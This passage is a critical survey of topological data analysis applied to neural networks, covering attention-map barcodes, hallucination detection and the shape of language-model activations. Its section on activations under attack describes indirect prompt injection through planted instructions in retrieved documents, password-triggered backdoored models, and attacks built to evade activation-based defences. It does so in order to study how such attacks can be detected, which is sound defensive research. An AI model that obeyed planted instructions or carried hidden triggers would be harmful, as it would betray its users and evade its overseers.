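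CKA was generally lower between networks with different kinds of input than between networks with the same kind. In fully connected networks the similarity rose with depth but stayed low, while in convolutional networks it fell in the later layers.

To stitch two networks together, McGuire and colleagues froze both and trained one affine layer between them. At some middle layers of the convolutional digit networks, stitching the early layers of a network trained on persistence images to the late layers of one trained on ordinary images worked as well as stitching two persistence-image networks. They suggest that networks trained on ordinary images may learn some topological features, or that persistence images also contain other information about the picture.

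Having only three classes could also explain the result. If the early layers already separate the classes, an affine layer trained with labels can move each one to the region that the later layers classify correctly, even if the two representations have little else in common. A linear probe on the early layers would show how much of the accuracy this explains. The comparison also uses only three or four pairs of networks per condition, and the networks trained on ordinary images were more accurate to begin with.

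## The topology of attention maps

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, compute new weighted graphs, called attention maps, for each text. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and uses attention heads to pass information between them. BERT-base, the 2018 language model that most of the early studies used, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so every text produces 144 attention maps.

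### From an attention map to a graph

An attention map is a table $W$ with a row and a column for every token. The entry $w_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. No weight is negative, and each row adds up to 1. The head computes

$$W=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{output}=WV$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three linear transformations of the tokens' activations and $d$ is their dimension. The output for each token is a weighted average of the rows of $V$.

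The table is not symmetric, because one token can attend strongly to another without the reverse being true. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, therefore link two tokens at a threshold if the weight in either direction reaches it. For barcodes, they turn the weights into distances, so strong attention means a short distance:

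$$d_{ij}=1-\max(w_{ij},w_{ji})$$

Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, also tried the smaller of the two weights, their mean and their product. The choice usually made little difference, but on film reviews the product gave accuracies between 54 and 86 percent, compared with about 90 for the mean. In models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT and Llama, tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. One of the two weights between different tokens is therefore always zero, so the smaller weight and the product are also always zero and therefore useless.

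Kushnareva and colleagues computed three groups of features for every head:

- **Counts at fixed thresholds:** β0 and β1 of the undirected graph, and the numbers of edges, directed cycles and strongly connected pieces of the directed graph. In a strongly connected piece, every token can reach every other by following the arrows.
- **Barcode statistics:** the number of bars, the sum, mean and variance of their lengths, their entropy, and the birth and death of the longest finite bar, among others.
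- **Distances to standard patterns**, such as every token attending to the previous token, the next token, punctuation, or one of the special tokens that BERT places at the start and end of a text.

The distance between a graph with edge set $E$ and a pattern with edge set $E'$ is $\sqrt{|E\,\triangle\,E'|/(|E|+|E'|)}$, where $E\,\triangle\,E'$ contains the edges that belong to only one of them. If both have four edges and share three, the distance is $\sqrt{2/8} = 0.5$. These distances aren't topological features, because reordering the tokens changes them but leaves every Betti number and barcode the same.

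### Counting loops without homology

The Betti numbers of a graph come from counting its edges and pieces. A graph with $V$ vertices starts as $V$ pieces, and each new edge either joins two pieces or closes a loop. After $E$ edges, $V-\beta_0$ of them have joined pieces and the rest have closed loops, so

$$\beta_1=E-V+\beta_0$$

Kushnareva and colleagues use the example sentence "I love you", which has five tokens, including the two special ones. The table shows how the graph of one BERT head changes as weaker edges disappear.

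| Edges kept | Number of edges | β0 | β1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of at least 0.2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the strongest | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In the first row, β1 = 6 − 5 + 1 = 2. For texts of equal length, β0 and β1 together give the same information as the number of pieces and the number of edges.

The H1 barcodes in the second group of features differ because they come from a complex with filled triangles. Two triangles that share a corner and a square with a triangle on top both have five vertices, six edges and β1 = 2 as graphs. Filling in the triangles leaves no loops in the first shape and one in the second. The complete graph on 128 tokens has 8,001 independent loops, and none remain when its triangles are filled.

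Filling in the triangles seems to add little accuracy. With BERT fine-tuned (trained further on the task) for 20 epochs, Perez and Reinauer's classifier recognised grammatical sentences with 83.3 percent accuracy using plain graphs and 83.4 percent using filled triangles. The plain version took about twice as long as BERT alone, and the filled version took up to 20 times as long as BERT.

### Detecting machine-written text

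Kushnareva and colleagues trained a logistic regression on these features to distinguish human-written from machine-written text, without training BERT any further. They cut every text to at most 128 tokens. The machine texts came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and GROVER, a model that writes news articles. The table shows accuracy in percent, and random guessing would give 50.

| Method | Web pages, GPT-2 Small | Product reviews, GPT-2 XL | News, GROVER |
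|---|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase counts | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Linear probe on BERT's output | 77.4 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Counts at thresholds | 86.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| Barcode statistics | 84.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Distances to patterns | 85.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| All three groups | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |

The combined features do about as well as fine-tuned BERT, although neither is much better than guessing on reviews and news. The distances to patterns do as well as the other two groups of features, so the success doesn't depend on topology. The linear probe is a weak baseline because it uses a single vector from the end of the network, while the attention features come from all 12 layers. A probe that used every layer would be a fairer comparison.

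The total length of the H0 bars alone gave 82 percent accuracy on the web pages. For 128 tokens, this total is 127 minus the weight of the maximum spanning tree. In the heads that Kushnareva and colleagues highlight, human texts had shorter bars, so attention was more concentrated on the tree's edges. The tree includes each token's strongest link, so the average of each token's largest attention weight might work nearly as well, but Kushnareva and colleagues did not test it.

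They also trained detectors on text from GPT-2 Small and tested them on text from three larger versions of GPT-2. The classifier that used counts at thresholds lost the least accuracy. This is a limited test of unseen generators, because all four models belong to one family and used the same sampling method. That method draws from all possible next words, including very unlikely ones, and may leave traces that text from current models lacks. The accuracy and robustness may not carry over to text from 2025 or 2026.

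### Judging whether a sentence is acceptable

In *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022), Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues used the same features to separate acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones such as "Maryann should leaving". The table gives Matthews correlations for BERT models in three languages, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect classification. The English sentences come from different sources than the training data, and those in the other two languages come from test sets.

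| Classifier | English | Italian | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT, linear probe on output | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.188 |
| Frozen BERT, mean H0 bar lengths | 0.372 | 0.055 | 0.169 |
| Frozen BERT, all features | 0.420 | 0.352 | 0.289 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.536 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, all features | 0.565 | 0.424 | 0.478 |

The features help a great deal when BERT is frozen (not trained on the task), but the probe without them does little better than guessing. With fine-tuning, the gains shrink to 0.03 and 0.04, and results on Swedish get slightly worse. Cherniavskii and colleagues emphasise much larger gains, up to 0.24, but these come from development sets.

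Their second experiment used BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?". For each head, they chose the sentence with the shorter mean H0 bar, meaning the stronger spanning tree, as the grammatical one. The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design.

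| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all 144 heads | 64.8 | 74.3 |
| Best single head | 75.4 | 81.9 |
| Best head for each grammatical phenomenon | 81.7 | 86.5 |
| Best group of heads | 84.3 | 87.8 |
| Comparing the model's word probabilities | 84.2 | 85.4 |

Human annotators score 88.6 percent. The best groups of heads are competitive with the word probabilities, but choosing those groups requires labelled pairs, while using the word probabilities does not. Cherniavskii and colleagues also report the best of five runs.

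A second rule, based on RTD, a measure of the divergence between two representations, reached 88.9 percent with RoBERTa. It compares the RTD between the two sentences' graphs in both directions. In the light version of RTD, the difference between the directions equals the difference in spanning-tree length, so the two rules make the same choice for sentences with the same number of tokens. The full version also includes loops, so its choices can differ, but the results were very similar, and BERT's best head scored 75.4 percent with either rule.

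In BERT, the best heads for individual phenomena were in layers 3, 6–9 and 11. One head in layer 7 was the best for two phenomena, scoring 96.7 percent on determiner-noun agreement, as in "these books", and 80.4 percent on binding, which governs what words like "herself" can refer to. RoBERTa's most useful heads were mainly in the middle and upper layers.

### Sentiment, spam and the separator token

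Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya (2022), in *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*, tested how well a classifier works using only β0 and β1. They computed both at six thresholds for each of the 144 heads, which gives 1,728 numbers, and trained a logistic regression on them. The first row of the table uses the class sizes that Perez and Reinauer report for nearly identical test data.

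| Accuracy in percent | Acceptability | Film reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the larger class | 70 | 55 | 86 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 82.0 | 91.7 | 98.7 |
| Betti numbers, 144 heads | 81.1 | 90.6 | 98.9 |
| Betti numbers, 12 best heads | 80.7 | 90.3 | 97.3 |
| Betti numbers, best head | 76.4 | 86.9 | 92.3 |

These features match BERT's performance, but they come from a BERT model already fine-tuned on the same task. Fine-tuning can change the attention maps so that positive and negative reviews produce different patterns. The results therefore show that counts of edges and pieces are enough to recover BERT's answer from its attention maps.

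Perez and Reinauer found that in the heads most useful to their classifier, nearly every token attended to the separator token at the end of the sentence. The spanning tree of such a map is a star with the separator at its centre. The map's H0 barcode is then a sorted list of the tokens' attention weights on the separator, each subtracted from 1. In these heads, a histogram of the separator's column in the attention map contains the same information.

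They also looked for a link between barcodes and the standard types of attention pattern, but found none. This is expected for H0, since a chain of tokens and a star have the same barcode if their edges have the same weights.

The topological classifier resisted 46 of 89 adversarial changes to film reviews that had fooled BERT, but these changes targeted only BERT.

### Detecting hallucinations

Hallucination detectors try to find answers that a language model has made up. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) consider models that answer from documents included in the prompt. Their method, TOHA, measures how strongly the response is tied to the prompt:

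1. Build the attention graph of the prompt and response, with distances of 1 minus the attention weight.
2. Set all distances within the prompt to 0.
3. Add up the H0 bar lengths and divide by the number of response tokens.
4. Average the result over at most ten heads, chosen with about 100 labelled examples.

The sum in step 3 is the length of the minimum spanning forest that attaches the response to the prompt. Suppose the first response token gives a weight of 0.8 to a prompt token, and the second gives 0.6 to the first and 0.3 to the prompt. The forest uses the edges with weights 0.8 and 0.6, so its length is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and the head's score is 0.3. Higher scores indicate hallucination.

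The table compares TOHA with other methods on Llama-2-13B. The scores are AUCs, where random guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe uses the model's hidden states and also had 100 labelled examples. SelfCheckGPT compares the response with 20 more responses to the same prompt, and maximum entropy measures how uncertain the model's word probabilities are.

| Method | Long answers (MS MARCO) | News summaries (CNN/DM) | Conversation (CoQA) | Reading questions (SQuAD) | One-sentence summaries (XSum) |
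|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOHA | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

TOHA does best on four of the five data sets, although on news summaries it is barely better than guessing. The comparison with the probe shows that TOHA works well with few labels. But a probe with thousands of weights easily overfits 100 examples, so the comparison doesn't show that attention maps contain more information than hidden states.

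TOHA was less dominant on newer models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024. On CoQA, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.95 with the Llama model, compared with TOHA's 0.84, and maximum entropy scored 0.85 with the Qwen model, compared with TOHA's 0.79.

Bazarova and colleagues also trained classifiers on different attention features from every head. With Mistral-7B on CoQA, the classifiers scored 0.98 using forest lengths, 0.77 using the entropy of the attention weights, and only 0.69 using standard topological features such as total bar length. When they replaced the forest in TOHA with the spanning tree of the whole graph, the scores on CoQA fell from about 0.90 to 0.75 in one model and 0.60 in another. TOHA's advantage therefore depends on separating the prompt from the response.

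That separation is not sufficient, however. Lookback Lens, an earlier method, compares how much attention goes to the prompt and to the response. With the same procedure for choosing heads, its features scored 0.76 on CoQA with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.90 for TOHA. The missing baseline is the strongest link of each response token. Linking every response token to the earlier token it attends to most already attaches the whole response $R$ to the prompt, so

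$$\text{forest length}\le\sum_{i\in R}\Big(1-\max_{j<i}w_{ij}\Big)$$

The right side can be computed without building a tree. For a one-token response, the two sides are equal, and TOHA's score is 1 minus the largest attention weight from that token to any prompt token. TOHA still detects some hallucinations in one-token responses, though less well than in longer ones.

*HalluZig* (2026) tracks attention graphs from layer to layer with zigzag persistence, a form of persistent homology in which edges can disappear as well as appear. It trains a supervised classifier on the resulting features, according to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025). The survey also describes LapEigvals, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the attention graph instead of barcodes.

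### Does a good classifier explain a head?

A classifier with hundreds of features can succeed without showing what any head does. Perez and Reinauer's classifier for acceptability reached 81.2 percent with all 144 heads and 82.1 percent with only the two highest-rated heads. But it did about as well when they removed the highest-rated heads and trained it on the rest. The information is present in many heads, so even the classifier may not depend on a highly rated head.

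Perez and Reinauer call this pruning, but they removed heads only from the classifier's input, and BERT still used all of them. Ablation, by contrast, means switching heads off inside the model and measuring how its behaviour changes. Perez and Reinauer cite work in which Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) disabled 40 percent of the heads and accuracy stayed high, and Voita and colleagues (2019) reduced a transformer from 48 heads to 10. Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) improved BERT's performance by disabling certain heads. A head's attention map can therefore contain task information that the model does not need from that head.

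An attention map also omits part of what a head does, because the head's output depends on $V$ as well as $W$. If the separator token's row of $V$ is close to zero, a head that attends almost entirely to the separator outputs almost nothing. The map's barcode would be the same if that row were large.

TOHA comes closest to an explanation. The heads it selects are often among the model's 25 strongest copying heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. When there is no earlier occurrence, they tend to attend to the first token of the prompt. Averaging the scores of the four strongest copying heads, which requires no labelled hallucinations, gave an AUC of 0.89 on CoQA with Llama-2-7B and 0.77 with Mistral-7B.

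This suggests that TOHA detects responses the model did not copy from the prompt. If so, it could wrongly flag a correct paraphrase. Ablation could test the explanation. If these heads do the copying, switching them off should reduce the answers' faithfulness to the documents more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

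## Point clouds of language-model hidden states

Every layer of a transformer produces one activation, usually called a hidden state, for each token. Attention maps do not include these activations. Any collection of hidden states forms a point cloud, and researchers have mainly studied three kinds of these point clouds.

| Cloud | One point is | What its shape can show |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token states | The activation at the last token of one prompt | How a model arranges many prompts relative to one another |
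| All token states of a prompt | The activation at one token of that prompt | How the parts of one text relate to one another |
| Input embedding table | The fixed vector for one vocabulary entry, before any layer | How the model arranges its vocabulary, regardless of context |

In a model that generates text from left to right, only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole prompt, so researchers usually use it to represent the prompt as one point. The barcode of a cloud of these points describes the whole collection of prompts and can't show whether any single prompt is unusual. Mixing thousands of prompts can also hide a small structure, such as a circle formed by the weekdays. A barcode computed from the hidden states of one prompt's tokens describes that prompt alone, but it also varies with prompt length because longer prompts have more points.

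### Activations under attack

The largest of these studies, *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025), compared last-token clouds from ordinary prompts with those from prompts that contain an attack. Fay and colleagues describe it as the first systematic use of persistent homology on the activations of large language models under attack. For the wider literature, they cite a 2026 survey by Sekuloski and colleagues on using TDA to understand language models.

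Their main data set has more than 62,000 prompts, each combining a user's request with a retrieved document. In the poisoned prompts, the document contains a planted instruction that competes with the user's request, an attack called indirect prompt injection. They ran the prompts through six models from the Phi-3, Mistral and Llama 3 families, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

At each of five layers, they drew 64 random subsamples of clean activations and 64 of poisoned ones, each containing 4,096 activations. They computed an H0 and an H1 barcode for each subsample and summarized the two barcodes together in 41 numbers. Of these, 35 are the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and quartiles of five quantities: H0 deaths, H1 births, H1 deaths, H1 bar lengths, and the ratio of birth to death for each loop. The other six are the number of bars, their total length and their persistent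 entropy, each for H0 and H1.

The poisoned clouds generally had longer H0 bars and fewer loops, and those loops appeared later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression, a confusing name because the activations are farther apart. However, the number of loops showed no consistent trend in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the poisoned clouds had more loops in the last layer of the smallest Phi-3 model.

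A second experiment used versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that Fay and colleagues had trained to answer certain questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. At all five layers of Llama, loops appeared later when the prompt lacked the password, as they did for poisoned prompts. In Mistral, this was true only at the first two of the five layers. At the other three, loops appeared later with the password, by 14.6 units at the last layer. The two kinds of attack therefore share a signature less consistently than the paper's conclusion suggests.

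### Subsamples against single activations

A logistic regression on the barcode statistics separated clean from poisoned subsamples perfectly in every model and layer. Fay and colleagues compared this result with those of three linear classifiers on Mistral 7B. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the direction that best separates the class averages relative to the spread within each class. A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the flat boundary with the widest margin, and logistic regression (LR) fits a probability to each side of a flat boundary. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Reduced" means that a sparse autoencoder first compressed the activations to 128 numbers.

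| Layer | LDA | SVM | LR | LDA, reduced | SVM, reduced | LR, reduced | Barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 99.5 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 64.3 | 62.3 | 100 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 81.3 | 67.3 | 100 |
| 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 100 |
| 32 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Fay and colleagues conclude that barcodes generally outperform the linear methods, especially in early layers. But the barcode classifier has a far easier task, because it labels a subsample of 4,096 activations that are all clean or all poisoned, while the linear classifiers label one activation at a time. For example, if a quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and its average differs by 0.1 between the two classes, classifying single activations by it gives 52 percent accuracy. Its average over 4,096 activations has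 a standard deviation of 1/64, so classifying subsamples by that average gives 99.9 percent accuracy.

A fair comparison would give the linear classifier the average activation of each subsample. The classifier would almost certainly be perfect too, given how well LDA does on single activations. The linear methods are also more useful for protecting a system, because a defender usually has to judge one prompt and doesn't have thousands known to be of the same kind.

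The low scores in the table aren't evidence of nonlinear structure either. All three classifiers fit flat boundaries to the same data, and LDA found one that correctly classifies 99.8 percent of the reduced activations at layer 8, so the SVM's 64 percent must come from how it was fitted. The autoencoder also differs from the ones interpretability researchers use. It compresses 4,096 dimensions to 128, while their dictionaries usually have many more entries than the activation has dimensions.

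The subsamples also overlap. If Fay and colleagues drew them from the whole data set, each activation appears in about eight of the 128, so the test subsamples share many activations with the training subsamples. Perfect accuracy on the test subsamples is therefore weaker evidence than perfect accuracy on new prompts would be.

Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes also separate the two kinds of activation with high accuracy, and they describe barcodes as complementary. In their view, barcodes show how the geometry of the two classes differs, while a probe shows that they differ. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the barcodes describe anything beyond how spread out the activations are.

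### Is it more than spread?

In Mistral, the mean H0 death was the most important statistic at every layer. It is the average edge length in the minimum spanning tree, so it measures the spacing between points. Before training the classifier, Fay and colleagues removed statistics that had a correlation above 0.5 with one they kept, which left four to nine of the original 41. Many of the removed statistics were correlated with the mean H0 death, and their number grew in deeper layers.

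Differences in the clouds' spread could explain most of the reported pattern, since enlarging a cloud lengthens every bar and makes every loop appear later. Fay and colleagues computed these barcodes from plain Euclidean distances and normalised for scale only in a separate analysis of neurons. A simple control would be to divide the distances in each cloud by their mean before computing the barcode. Fay and colleagues could also retrain the classifier, without computing new barcodes, on only the statistics that don't depend on scale, such as the number of loops and the ratios of birth to death.

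The drop in the number of loops is the best evidence for a difference in shape, since enlarging a cloud doesn't change how many loops it has. But the number of accidental loops depends on how many directions the points vary in. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariances as the poisoned activations might have fewer loops than one with the covariances of the clean activations, in which case the covariances alone would account for the drop.

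Fay and colleagues report two simpler measurements that also distinguish the classes. One, which does not require a barcode, is the mean cosine distance between the changes in activation that clean or poisoned texts cause relative to a baseline. In deeper layers this distance was typically higher for poisoned texts, meaning that their activation changes pointed in more varied directions. In the middle layers of the largest Llama model it was lower. A possible reason for the greater variety is that the planted instructions come from several different collections, which makes the text more varied. Adding equally varied but harmless instructions to clean prompts would test this.

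The other measurement applies PCA to the 30 nearest neighbours of each activation and compares the variance in the strongest direction with the variance in all the others. In the middle layers, activations varied in more directions than on clean prompts when the model carried out or ignored the planted instruction, and in fewer when it refused the instruction. This linear method gives the paper's clearest link between geometry and behaviour.

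Fay and colleagues also tested attacks from a public competition, including some designed to evade a defence based on activations. At layer 16 of Mistral, the clean cloud had 12 loops and the attack cloud had 4. But the clean barcode had 64 H0 bars and the attack barcode only 50, so the clean cloud had more distinct points. A cloud with fewer points tends to have fewer loops and longer H0 bars, which is the pattern the test was meant to detect. However, the mean H0 death was lower for the attacks (51.7 compared with 55.4), although the median was higher.

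### Neurons in neighbouring layers

The analysis that did normalise scale computes a barcode for each prompt from a two-dimensional point cloud. Each point represents a neuron, and its coordinates are that neuron's activations in two consecutive layers. Most neurons' activations change little from one layer to the next, so most points lie close to a diagonal line, and loops form where neurons depart from it.

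In Mistral, the total length of the loop bars was greater for clean prompts in early layers and for poisoned prompts after about layer 12. Llama 3 8B had a similar crossover around layer 15, but in Phi-3-mini the total was greater for clean prompts throughout. The differences disappeared when Fay and colleagues shuffled the neurons, which they take as confirmation that the effect depends on specific connections between neurons.

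But shuffling also destroys the correlation *r* between the two layers. Once each layer has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, *r* determines how tightly the points follow the diagonal, because their variance is 1 + *r* along it and 1 − *r* across it. If poisoned prompts have a different *r*, the loops will differ too. Plotting *r* against depth for both kinds of prompt would be the obvious baseline, and would take a tiny fraction of the time.

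One way to find the most informative layers without labels may be to look for the layers where a barcode statistic varies most over all prompts. For total loop length, the rank correlation between this variance and the difference between the classes was 0.78 in Mistral and 0.93 in Llama 3 8B. Part of this correlation is automatic, because in an equal mixture of two classes whose averages differ by *d*, the difference alone adds *d*²/4 to the variance. The method would be less reliable in ordinary use, where attacks are rare and add very little variance.

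### Following loops through the layers

Separate barcodes for each layer don't show whether a loop in one layer is the same as a loop in the next. Two layers can each have one loop of equal length made from completely different prompts. Ordinary persistent homology can't match loops across layers because a filtration only adds edges, whereas prompts that are neighbours in one layer may not be neighbours in the next.

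Zigzag persistence can track topological features across layers because it allows edges and triangles to be removed as well as added. One version inserts a shared complex between each pair of neighbouring layers, containing only what the two layers' complexes have in common. Moving from the first layer to the shared complex removes edges and triangles, and moving from there to the second layer adds new ones. The resulting bars measure how many layers each feature survives.

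For example, suppose four prompts form a ring without diagonals in layers 5, 6 and 7. A diagonal appears in layer 8 and fills the ring with two triangles, so the loop's bar covers layers 5 to 7. If the ring instead loses an edge in layer 6 and regains it in layer 7, the barcode across layers has two short bars, even though the separate barcodes of layers 5 and 7 are the same.

According to Fay and colleagues, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2024) used zigzag persistence to track topological features through the layers of language models. They used the results to measure the similarity between layers, which can guide the removal of layers that change little. Pruning with a plain count of the neighbours each prompt keeps from one layer to the next would test whether homology is needed.

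### How fine-tuning changes the cloud

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) follows the same kind of last-token cloud during the fine-tuning of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on conversations chosen by human raters. TinyLlama, Gemma 3 and Mistral were base models, and Phi-3-mini had already been trained to follow instructions. Each model was trained on helpful answers, harmless answers, or a mixture. The training left the original weights unchanged and adjusted only small added matrices.

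At each checkpoint they ran 750 fixed prompts through the model, 250 of each of three kinds, and computed barcodes separately for each kind. Each cloud has 250 points, and they drew 64 overlapping subsamples of 160 points from it. They summarised the barcodes with 41 statistics adapted from Fay and colleagues, and measured the speed of change by the 2-Wasserstein distance between the H1 barcodes of consecutive checkpoints.

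This speed rose, peaked and fell within the first 50 training steps. It peaked at step 15 or 20 in Gemma and at step 5 or 10 in Phi-3-mini and Mistral. Each step used 32 examples, so Gemma's peak came after at most 640 examples. Repeating the runs with three random seeds gave nearly the same curves for the three base models.

To check that the change was concentrated early in training, Malhotra and colleagues calculated the share that occurred in the first third, then recalculated it with the checkpoints in random order. The real share was significantly higher in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data. This null model tests only timing, so a change in scale could pass it without any change in shape. For example, if the mean distance between activations grew by 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over six intervals, the first third would account for 76 percent of the growth, which would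 also exceed the shuffled share.

### Why the loops keep changing

Malhotra and colleagues compared the H1 barcode with three simpler measures: how far the centre of the cloud moved, its total variance and the mean distance between its points. All three also peaked early, but they soon returned to their baseline, by about step 35 for the centre and the variance in Gemma, while the barcode continued to change. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology detects a reorganisation that the simpler measures do not.

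Random movement of individual activations could produce the same result. The three simpler measures are averages, in which random movements mostly cancel. If 250 activations each move by 1 in independent random directions, their centre moves by only about 0.06. Shifts in a barcode's bars don't cancel, because the 2-Wasserstein distance adds up their squares. Malhotra and colleagues found that a Gaussian cloud with the same number of points and dimensions has about 238 loops, all of them accidental. If each loop's bar shifts by 0.1, the distance is 1.5.

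A better baseline would be the average distance each prompt's activation moves between checkpoints, which is easy to compute because the prompts stay the same. If this distance also remains high after step 35, the continuing change in the barcode needs no special explanation. Adding a random perturbation of the same size to every activation and recomputing the barcode would show how much change to expect from noise.

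The Gaussian comparison also limits what one can conclude from persistent entropy. The Gaussian cloud had an H0 entropy of about 5.07, the maximum for 159 bars (ln 159 ≈ 5.07). The fine-tuned models were close to this maximum, so their H0 bars were nearly equal in length. Entropy fell during fine-tuning in the three base models and rose in Phi-3-mini. Malhotra and colleagues attribute this difference to Phi-3-mini's starting point as an instruction-tuned model, but one such model isn't enough to separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of Phi-3's other features.

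The study also does not establish that different training data leave different topological signatures. At the end of training there was only one run for each kind of data, so the differences might be no larger than those between two runs on the same data. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a permutation test impossible. For the early steps, they had three runs for each kind of data, and the three kinds were indistinguishable (p ≥ 0.92). They also warn that treating overlapping subsamples as independent greatly exaggerates statistical significance, which is a good reason for caution about other studies that use subsamples.

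The base models' refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at about 2 to 3 percent while their barcodes changed, so activations can change without affecting refusals. Word probabilities are a more sensitive measure than refusals, and they changed at almost the same time as the barcodes, with the barcode's peak coming at most one checkpoint earlier.

### The tokens of a single question

A cloud made from the tokens of one prompt avoids the problem of judging whole batches. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, used such clouds to recognise ill-posed questions, meaning questions that are ambiguous, lack necessary information or contradict themselves. From one layer they computed seven numbers:

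- **From H0:** the mean bar length, the persistent entropy, and the share of the total length that belongs to the five longest bars.
- **From H1:** the total bar length and the longest bar, both divided by the largest distance in the cloud, the persistent entropy, and whether there are any loops at all.

Their theorem gives conditions under which the mean H0 length and the longest loop separate well-posed from ill-posed questions. It assumes that a question's tokens are arranged like its possible answers, in separate groups or a ring when there are several answers. The result depends mostly on this assumption, and the theorem can't show that the assumption holds in a real model.

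The experiments compared a logistic regression on the seven topological features with one on the activations of the seven neurons that best predict ambiguity. The scores are macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, averaged over eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The topological features scored 78.6 and the neurons 75.5 at telling clear questions from ambiguous ones, and 39.4 and 36.6 at sorting questions into nine types. Seven neurons out of thousands are a weak baseline, yet they scored higher than the topological features on the first task in three of the eight models. A linear probe on the full activation would be a much stronger test.

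The topological scores on the first task are similar across models, from 78.0 to 79.3, while the neuron scores range from 66.5 to 83.6. Models from four families and of very different sizes should not all represent ambiguity equally well, so the similarity suggests that the seven numbers mostly reflect a property of the text, such as its length. The data set pairs each ambiguous question with a clearer version, and making a question clearer usually adds words, as in "Who won the cup?" and "Who won the women's cup in 2015?" Because the number of tokens directly affects the H0 bars, a classifier given only the token count is an essential comparison.

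Jiang and colleagues also used the features to steer models towards asking for clarification or declining to answer. For each new question, their method finds training questions with similar topological features, some that the model handled well and some that it answered too directly. It then adds the difference between the average activations of the two groups to the model's hidden states. Across two models and two data sets, the steered models responded acceptably 51 percent of the time on average, compared with 27 percent for the rival method.

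However, the rival method changed only the seven selected neurons, while the topological method changed the whole activation. That difference alone could explain the gain. A comparison with training questions chosen at random, or by the similarity of their activations, would show whether the topological features help find better examples.

### Written reasoning steps

In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed barcodes of a model's reasoning from its written steps rather than its hidden states. They used a separate language model to turn each step into a vector. They compared prompting a model to reason in a single chain, in a tree with alternative branches, and in a graph whose branches can merge again.

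On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 67 percent for chains, 75.5 percent for trees and 79 percent for graphs. The average number of loops was 0.08, 0.27 and 0.70, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that richer topology goes with higher accuracy. But they had added a code for each step's position to its vector, and the codes differed between chains, trees and graphs. The clouds therefore already contain information about the prompting method, and some of the loops may come from the codes.

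Trees and graphs also produce more steps, and so more points that can form loops. Li and colleagues acknowledge that loops predict accuracy worse than the number of tokens or the running time does. When they considered only the steps that led to the final answer, higher accuracy instead went with fewer loops and shorter reasoning. Both results are consistent with length being the main factor.

### Does the vocabulary lie on a smooth surface?

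Many theorems about recovering a shape from points assume that the points come from a manifold, a space that looks like flat space of a fixed dimension up close. A curve, a sphere and a Klein bottle are manifolds, but a disc with a wire attached is not, because its dimension changes where the wire meets the disc. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tests this assumption on the input embedding tables of language models, including GPT-2.

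The test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance *r* of a given token. On a *d*-dimensional manifold, this count grows in proportion to *r*<sup>*d*</sup>, at least for small *r*. Doubling the distance therefore doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. A graph of log(count) against log(*r*) should be a straight line with slope *d*.

The paper also considers a looser model, a fiber bundle, which here resembles a surface with some thickness. A thick sheet looks three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness and two-dimensional at larger ones, so under this model the slope can fall as *r* grows but shouldn't rise. The test rejects the manifold model if the slope changes significantly, and also rejects the fiber bundle model if that change is an increase.

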